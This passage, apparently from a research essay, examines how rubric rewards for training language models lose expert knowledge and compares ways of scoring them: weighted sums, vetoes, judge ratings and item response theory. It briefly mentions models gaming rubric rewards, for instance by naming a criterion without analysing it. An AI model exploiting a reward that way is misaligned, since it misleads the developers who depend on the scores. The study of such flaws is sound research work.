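The gap also depends on who is choosing. Criteria captured experts' selections best and crowds' votes worst. For creative writing, the gap disappeared on best-of lists compiled by experts. It remained large in academic peer review, where criteria captured 61% of predictable preference for acceptance decisions and 64% for prizes. In law, journalism, mathematics and programming, they generally captured 85% or more.

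Two annotators compared texts that the criteria had underrated with texts that the criteria had not. They often mentioned clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, but struggled to describe these qualities further. Novelty is especially hard for a rubric to capture because it depends on what other people have already written, and a judge that sees one output at a time can't make that comparison.

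When the two models ranked AI-generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalating action, a payoff and dialogue, while the full-text model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. This suggests that a model trained to write fiction using the criteria might produce eventful scenes that all sound alike, but Spangher and colleagues haven't trained one, so the prediction is untested. Language models also derived these criteria from people's choices, and experts' critiques might name qualities they missed. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the whole gap between the two models is tacit knowledge.

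### A test for systematic loss

Developers can find out which kinds of content their process discards. Two people independently label each piece of content in a sample of critiques by kind, such as a location, a condition or a reason. They then check whether each piece survives in the rubric. A condition survives only if the judge could use the rubric to tell the cases where the criticism applies from those where it doesn't. The survival rate for each kind is the share of its pieces that survive.

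The labels will be somewhat subjective. After three rounds of discussion, the copy-editors in the slop study still scored only 0.37 to 0.44 for agreement on which categories of fault a text contained, where 1 is perfect agreement. Developers should therefore report how often the two coders agreed and settle the differences before counting.

A low survival rate doesn't show that the loss matters. To test that, developers restore one kind of content to the rubric, using the experts' own words, and see whether the rubric agrees with more held-out expert preferences. Here is an example with invented counts, for a rubric that agrees with experts on 69% of 1,000 held-out pairs before anything is restored:

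| Kind of content | Found in critiques | Kept in rubric | Survival rate | Agreement after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | 80 | 12 | 15% | 70% |
| Conditions | 60 | 18 | 30% | 72% |
| Reason | 90 | 27 | 30% | 71% |
| Suggested repair | 50 | 20 | 40% | 69% |
| Degree of confidence | 25 | 0 | 0% | 69% |
| Approved omission | 20 | 2 | 10% | 72% |
| Quality that is hard to define | 40 | 10 | 25% | 69% |

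In this example, the experts' doubts are all lost, but restoring them has no effect. Approved omissions are the rarest kind, but restoring the 18 that were lost raises agreement by 3 points. Restoring comments about hard-to-define qualities doesn't help, which could mean that these qualities don't affect the experts' choices or that the judge can't recognise them from the experts' words. Showing the judge examples of outputs with and without the quality would help to distinguish between these explanations.

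Small gains should be interpreted cautiously. Suppose restoring conditions changed the result on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, 65 for the better and 35 for the worse. The gain would be 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2. Testing seven kinds also creates a roughly 30% chance that at least one would seem to make a difference by luck alone, if the tests were independent. A promising result should be repeated on new pairs.

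Restoring content also makes the rubric longer and more detailed, which could affect the judge regardless of what the content says. As a control, developers can attach the same conditions or reasons to the wrong items. If agreement rises just as much, the experts' content wasn't responsible for the increase.

Han and Kim's experiment shows why developers need expert preferences as well as a control. On news summaries, clarifying disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.090, while rewriting other clauses raised it by 0.016. But clarifying the disputed clauses did not increase the judges' agreement with people.

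*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) ran the reverse test by removing content from rubrics for Yuanbao, a Chinese AI assistant that searches the web. People compared 2,000 pairs of search results, and an AI judge agreed with them 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, removing the detailed sub-criteria lowered it by 5.0, and weighting all criteria equally lowered it by only 0.3. The largest drop came from removing the negative criteria, which fits the concern about rubrics that only reward adding things. But language models wrote these rubrics, so the figures don't show what is lost when a critique is split into items.

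The reductions in that study, including 1.6 points from using one model instead of several to write the rubric, add up to 13.4 points, more than the 10.6 that the whole rubric contributed. The parts evidently depend on each other. The parts of a critique would too, since a reason often implies the conditions under which it applies. Developers should also restore all the lost information at once and then remove one kind at a time.

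*ReportLogic* (2026), which evaluates the reasoning in long AI-written reports, compares judgments made under three conditions: no rubric, general definitions, and a rubric that points to particular passages and gives a good and a bad example for each criterion. This design could be adapted to test the effects of pointing to passages and giving examples. The third condition adds both at once, so separating their effects would take a fourth condition with only one of them.

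### What richer items can recover

A defender of rubrics can reply that most of these losses come from badly written items, since an item can specify when it applies, where to look and what a good answer looks like. The criteria in Yoshida and colleagues' method include conditions, boundaries and examples, though on real comments from Exposía their advantage over no rubric was within the variation between runs. Sharma and colleagues got a small but more consistent improvement in the judge's verdicts by adding a few short examples to each item.

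Better rubric items can make judgments much more accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose between pairs of responses using a rubric. They picked the right response 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Google's Gemini. No AI judge was involved, so the difference came from the rubrics. The study covered only 100 comparisons and doesn't identify which kinds of content the weaker rubrics lacked.

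However, richer items are harder to judge. For example, "If the baby is under three months old, calls for same-day care before giving any other advice" sets a condition, what the answer must say and where it must say it. In 32.9% of the mistaken verdicts that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge gave credit for an item with several requirements although the answer missed one. Developers can reduce this risk by having the judge decide first whether the condition applies, and only then whether the answer meets the requirement.

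### When compression helps

Shortening a set of critiques can also improve it, because a single critique reflects chance as well as the instructor's standards. Pairs of instructors who scored the same Exposía draft agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.27 across the criteria, and they agreed least about content such as motivation and methodology. On many criteria, instructors gave nearly every draft the same score, which lowers the correlation, but much of what one instructor records is still specific to that instructor or that day.

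Pooling removes some of this noise. If the instructors' errors are independent, the correlation between the average scores of two groups of *k* instructors is:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* at 0.27, the scores of two groups of ten experts would correlate at about 0.79. The formula applies to scores, but criticisms that many experts make should likewise be more dependable than a remark that one expert made once.

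Pooling critiques can also reveal a standard that none of them states. One doctor complains that the call for same-day care comes after a list of causes. Another complains that an answer about a burn explains how skin heals before telling the reader to cool the burn, and a third that an answer about poisoning leaves the emergency number until the end. Together, these complaints support a general rule that an answer should open with the most urgent action. An item based on that rule would also apply to a nosebleed or a snakebite, which no critique mentioned, and would restore the concern about where advice appears, which each separate item would have lost.

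*RubricReviewer* (2026), a system that writes reviews of scientific papers, offers some evidence that experts share such standards. It combines general criteria drawn from many human reviews with criteria for the paper's field and for the paper itself. Together these covered 80.5% of the points that human reviewers raised. Coverage fell to 25.1% without the general criteria, while removing either of the other sets lowered it by less than 2 percentage points. This comparison favors general criteria, because a broad item such as "the experiments support the claims" can match many specific complaints without capturing what was wrong.

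Pooling critiques is dangerous because it treats a rare criticism as noise. If only one doctor in ten notices that an answer recommends aspirin for a feverish child, a process that keeps only recurring criticisms will drop the most important one. Frequency can show developers which criticisms experts share, but a doctor should review the ones that appear only once before developers discard them.

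## What is lost when items are added into one score

A reward can rank outputs in the wrong order even if experts approve of every item and the judge makes none of the errors described earlier. The three-item rubric for the feverish baby gives these points to two answers:

| Answer | Same-day care | Likely causes | Clear language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the causes, then calls for same-day care | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
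| Calls for same-day care first and omits the causes | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

All six verdicts are correct, yet the doctor prefers the answer with 6 points. Changing the weights would fix some misrankings, but others need a new item or a different way of combining the verdicts.

### What new weights can fix

Weights can fix a misranking when the rubric has the right items but values them wrongly. If the three items counted equally, an answer that only listed the causes in clear language would beat one that only called for same-day care by 2 points to 1. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, the answer calling for same-day care would win by 5 to 3.

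Any formula that uses only the verdicts on each item must give two answers with identical verdicts the same reward. Suppose another answer calls for same-day care first and then lists the causes. It scores 8, the same as the answer that starts with the causes, because both meet all three items. To separate them, the developers need a new item, such as "gives the urgent advice first". That item must be worth more than 2 points for the answer that omits the causes to beat the one that starts with them.

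Even with the new item, a weighted sum can fail. Suppose the doctor finds a list of causes useful after the urgent advice but harmful when it delays that advice:

- Of two answers that open with the urgent advice, the doctor prefers the one that goes on to list the causes. The item about causes must therefore have a positive weight.
- Of two answers that leave the urgent advice until later, the doctor prefers the one without the list. The same item must therefore have a negative weight.

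No weight can be both positive and negative. Changing the other weights doesn't help, because the two answers in each pair have the same verdicts on all the other items.

Developers can use the same argument to check a larger set of choices. For each choice, they subtract the rejected answer's verdict on each item from the chosen answer's. If each item's differences add up to zero across the choices, no weights can reproduce all the choices. Weights that did would give the chosen answer a higher score every time, so the score differences would all be positive and couldn't add up to zero.

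A weighted sum also fails when one feature of an answer makes another unnecessary. If an answer suggests giving a baby paracetamol, a doctor may want it to include the right dose. If the answer says to give no medicine until a doctor has seen the baby, it doesn't need a dose, and including one might encourage the parent to give the drug. The dose item would need a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second.

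The developers could solve this with a conditional item, such as "gives the right dose if it suggests paracetamol". In principle, they could turn any scoring rule based on met-or-unmet verdicts into a weighted sum by adding an item for every combination of the original ones. But 20 items have more than a million combinations, so developers have to choose the few that matter. Critiques can help, because experts often state these combinations with words like "unless" and "only if".

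Some rubric items are prerequisites for others. When item scores are simply added, an answer may earn points for explaining why a young baby's fever is dangerous without ever telling the parent to seek care. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) calls the usual sum "flat" because it ignores such dependencies. The paper's alternative is to graph how the items depend on each other, use the graph to adjust the judge's scores, and then add them up. This requires a person or model to identify the dependencies correctly for each rubric.

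### Vetoes

Experts sometimes treat a fault as disqualifying. A doctor would reject an answer that recommends aspirin for the baby, however good the rest is. A weighted sum can represent this if the penalty exceeds the total points an answer can earn. With a 9-point penalty, an answer that meets all three items but recommends aspirin scores −1, below an answer that meets none of them.

Developers often give pitfalls weights that are much too small to outweigh an answer's other merits. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer that falls into a pitfall but meets one more essential item therefore scores 0.1 higher than an otherwise equal answer that avoids the pitfall.

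A veto sets the reward to zero when an answer has a disqualifying fault. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each item meant to stop a model from exploiting the rubric, so failing any one of these items makes the reward zero. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that carry out banking tasks, gets the same result by subtraction. For single-turn tasks, it takes a score between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 for each mandatory item failed, and replaces any negative result with zero.

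Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used vetoes to train a model that answers questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics from images and reference answers. The reward combines the final answer with the rubric:

$$R = V\left(0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

*V* is 0 if the judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, and 1 otherwise. If the judge returns no usable verdict on a pitfall, the veto doesn't apply.

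Training on final answers alone averaged 66.25 across general and academic benchmarks. Adding the rubric raised the average to 67.74, and crediting each item to the relevant part of the response raised it to 68.04. None of these comparisons isolates the veto, so it may have contributed much of the gain or none. The judge also did not receive the images, so a mistake in the wording of a pitfall could cause it to veto a correct answer.

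Vetoes also give the model less to learn from. If every answer to a prompt recommends aspirin, all the rewards are zero and training can't favour the least bad answer. A large penalty with no floor at zero avoids this problem but, like a veto, can leave the model learning less about the differences between acceptable answers. In a group of answers with 8, 8, 6 and 6 points, the gap between an 8 and a 6 is two standard deviations. If one of the 8-point answers recommended aspirin and fell to −1, the same gap would shrink to about 0.6 standard deviations.

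*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) softens the veto. Each essential item receives a score from 0 to 1, and the reward falls to zero if any of them scores below 0.5 or at least two are only partly satisfied. A single borderline verdict therefore can't reduce the reward of an otherwise good answer to zero.

### Leaving the weighing to the judge

Developers can give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating instead of writing more rules. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their implicit version, GPT-4o-mini read the items along with labels such as "essential" and "optional" and rated the response from 1 to 10.

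The researchers trained models with explicit and implicit aggregation on medical and science questions, using rubrics drawn from reference answers. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". However, the two rewards differ in more than how they weigh the items. The explicit judge checks each item separately, while the implicit judge scores the response as a whole, so its score can reflect qualities that no item mentions.

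The importance labels may not have mattered much either. In a separate comparison on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained with them scored 37.2%, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. The judge may have inferred importance from the items' wording, or the labels may have been inaccurate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a better-controlled comparison. Its researchers trained the same small model on medical rubrics several times. In most of the runs below, they kept the wording of every item and changed only how the verdicts were combined or weighted. An AI judge then scored the models on criteria that physicians had agreed on and on criteria specific to each conversation:

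| Reward used in training | Physicians' agreed criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of items that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge's overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The researchers tripled the points for critical items, gave none for formatting or duplicate items, and penalised unnecessary tests. These new weights didn't help, although others might have.

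Grouping changes the formula to:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

*W* is the total weight of the items in group *k*, and the product is 1 only if the answer meets all of them. ProRubric, the paper's method, has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending with a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained with ProRubric wrote about 5,300 characters, half as many as the model trained on the weighted sum. It also met both of the physicians' criteria that the other model failed.

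The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to show what each reward encouraged. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Under the grouped rule, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but the deletion still lowered it by only 0.8. One likely reason is that many groups had already failed and could not lose any more points. Under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points, which is still small given that paraphrasing an answer changed the rewards by about 1 point.

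Grouping can also make it harder for a model to learn. Suppose a group has five equally weighted items and the model meets each item half the time. Meeting one more item adds a fifth of the group's weight under a weighted sum, but under the grouped rule it adds nothing unless the answer also meets the other four, which happens one time in 16 if the items are independent. When the researchers put every item into a single group, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets they compared.

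None of these rules solved the problem, since every trained model in the table did far worse than the untrained one on the physicians' agreed criteria. In science, grouping the original items or using an overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there too. The rubrics came from existing collections, not from expert critiques, and no physician compared the trained models' answers.

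The rubrics that ARGO produced to match a reward model also moved from complicated scoring rules to the judge's own weighing. In one experiment, Sodhi and colleagues used a reward model trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubrics changed in three stages:

- For the first 200 steps, they contained many gates, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score for instructions that facilitate harm.
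- From step 200 to step 599, they relied on percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy.
- From step 600, they dropped most gates and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

Agreement with the reward model rose sharply twice, roughly when one stage ended and the next began. The researchers say the gates were easy to misapply. But the criteria also changed, so the simpler scoring may not have caused the improvement. The judge had to apply the gates itself, and code that applied them exactly might have worked better. If the reward model underestimated a rare but dangerous fault, a gate against that fault would lower agreement with the reward model even if experts wanted the gate.

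### The cost to auditing

With a weighted sum, a developer can see that an answer earned 2 points for its list of causes and ask the doctor whether it should have. If the judge instead gives a single overall rating, such as 7 out of 10, the developer can't tell whether the list helped, hurt or made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice of method to developers. An overall rating is even harder to interpret when items conflict, because the judge may favor one item over another without stating it, as Pan and colleagues found.

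*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which the judge marks every criterion as pass or fail and then gives an overall verdict. On content-generation tasks, this judge agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.79, versus 0.49 for a judge that compared outputs without criteria. Some of the gain probably came from having criteria at all. The developer can also inspect the result for each criterion, although the overall verdict may not follow from these results.

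Developers can check this by finding the weights that best reproduce the judge's overall ratings from its item verdicts. If the list of causes has a large positive weight, they can ask the doctor about it. They can also show the doctor the answers whose ratings these weights predict worst.

A weighted sum is only easy to audit if the weights mean what they appear to mean. They may not if the judge gives each item a continuous score, such as how much more likely it is to answer "yes" than "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that the real influence of an item is then:

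$$\text{influence} = w_k\left(\text{mean score when met} - \text{mean score when unmet}\right)$$

If two items have equal weights, but the judge's scores differ between responses by 20 points on one and 5 on the other, the first has four times the influence on the reward. This could happen simply because one item is easier for the judge to check.

Correcting the imbalance can make the ranking worse. When the researchers used the true verdicts to rescale scores from the judge Mistral-7B so that every item had the same influence, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This was partly because rescaling magnified the noise in items where the judge could barely tell met from unmet. Converting the original scores to met-or-unmet verdicts lowered the share to 31.4%, largely because of ties. The study defined the correct ranking by the number of items each answer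 truly met, so it can't show whether experts would want that ranking.

### Treating verdicts as evidence of quality

In a school exam, a correct answer to a hard question says more about a strong student than a correct answer to an easy one. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, uses this idea to estimate ability from a pattern of answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that an output of quality *z* meets item *j* with probability:

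$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates better outputs from worse ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P(v_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term keeps the estimate close to average when there is little evidence. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the item's text, and its predictions are updated with new verdicts during training.

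Suppose two items have equal points, difficulties of 0 and 1, and *a* and *σ* both equal to 1. An answer that meets only the easier item gets a reward of about 0.25, and one that meets only the harder item gets about 0.30. A weighted sum would give both answers the same reward. On medical rubrics, the method separated 83.3% of pairs of answers that met the same number of items, although this doesn't show that experts would break the ties the same way.

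Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B once with this reward and once with a weighted sum. Averaged over four datasets, the share of rubric items met was 1.7 percentage points higher with the new reward. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for a Llama model, and each result comes from a single training run. The new reward also produced shorter answers with all three models, which is encouraging because rubric training often makes answers longer. However, the main measure was still the share of rubric items met rather than expert preference.

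The method also reduces judging because it can estimate which items are most informative about quality. On medical and science questions, checking half the items cut requests to the judge by 49%. Averaged over the four datasets, the resulting models scored within 0.1 points of models trained on a weighted sum of all the items.

Rubric Response Theory can't correct the ranking of the two answers about the feverish baby. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting an additional item always raises the reward when the other verdicts stay the same. The answer that starts with the causes meets every item the other answer meets, plus the item about causes, so it gets the higher reward. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each item, which isn't true of the item about causes because the doctor would let the answer omit them.

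An item's difficulty is also different from its importance. If very few answers name the warning signs that mean a patient should go straight to hospital, the method treats that item as hard and reduces the reward only slightly when an answer leaves them out. A doctor might consider that omission one of the most serious.

### Testing the rule alone

An ordinary preference test can't show whether the formula is at fault, because the judge may also have made mistakes. To test the formula alone, developers can replace the judge's verdicts with an expert's:

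1. An expert compares pairs of new outputs and chooses the better one in each, without seeing the rubric.
2. Later, the same expert marks every rubric item as met or unmet for each output.
3. Developers put these verdicts into each scoring rule and count how often the output with the higher score is the one the expert chose.

To test implicit aggregation in the same way, developers can give a language model the items and the expert's verdicts but not the outputs. If the model agrees with the expert much more often when it can also read the outputs, the extra agreement comes from something the verdicts don't record.

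The pairs where a rule fails show what kind of repair might help. Here are invented results for a weighted sum on 200 pairs:

| Verdicts on the two outputs | Pairs | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 30 | 15 (ties count as half) |
| One meets all the items the other meets, and more | 90 | 74 |
| Each meets an item the other doesn't | 80 | 52 |

The weighted sum agrees with the expert on 141 of the 200 pairs, or 70.5%. New positive weights could improve agreement only in the last row, raising the total to at most 84.5%. Distinguishing the outputs in the 30 pairs with identical verdicts would require new or more detailed items. In 16 pairs, the expert rejected the output that met more items, so at least one item probably rewards something the expert doesn't want, or wants only in some circumstances.

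Pan and colleagues found hardly any conflicts of this last kind when people rated outputs on general criteria. Such conflicts may be more common with items that only check whether something is present, like the list of causes. A few could also be the expert's mistakes, so developers should ask the expert for reasons before changing the rubric.

JudgmentBench comes close to this test, but no lawyer both scored a task with the rubric and compared outputs on that task. Its many tied items and its penalties for excellent work suggest problems with both the items and the way they were added. Goel and colleagues had the same experts grade rubric items and compare research plans, so their data could be used to test different rules for combining items directly.

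As with any other change to a rubric, developers should test new weights or conditions on fresh prompts. If every prompt has its own rubric, developers can fit weights for types of items, such as essential facts or pitfalls.

They should then repeat the test with the judge's verdicts, because the rule that works best with an expert's verdicts may not work best with an unreliable judge's. Suppose a rubric has four veto items and the judge wrongly reports a violation in 5% of checks. If the errors are independent, about 19% of answers with no disqualifying fault will receive a reward of zero. A weighted sum with modest penalties would rank some dangerous answers too high, but it would reduce the rewards of these good answers by less.
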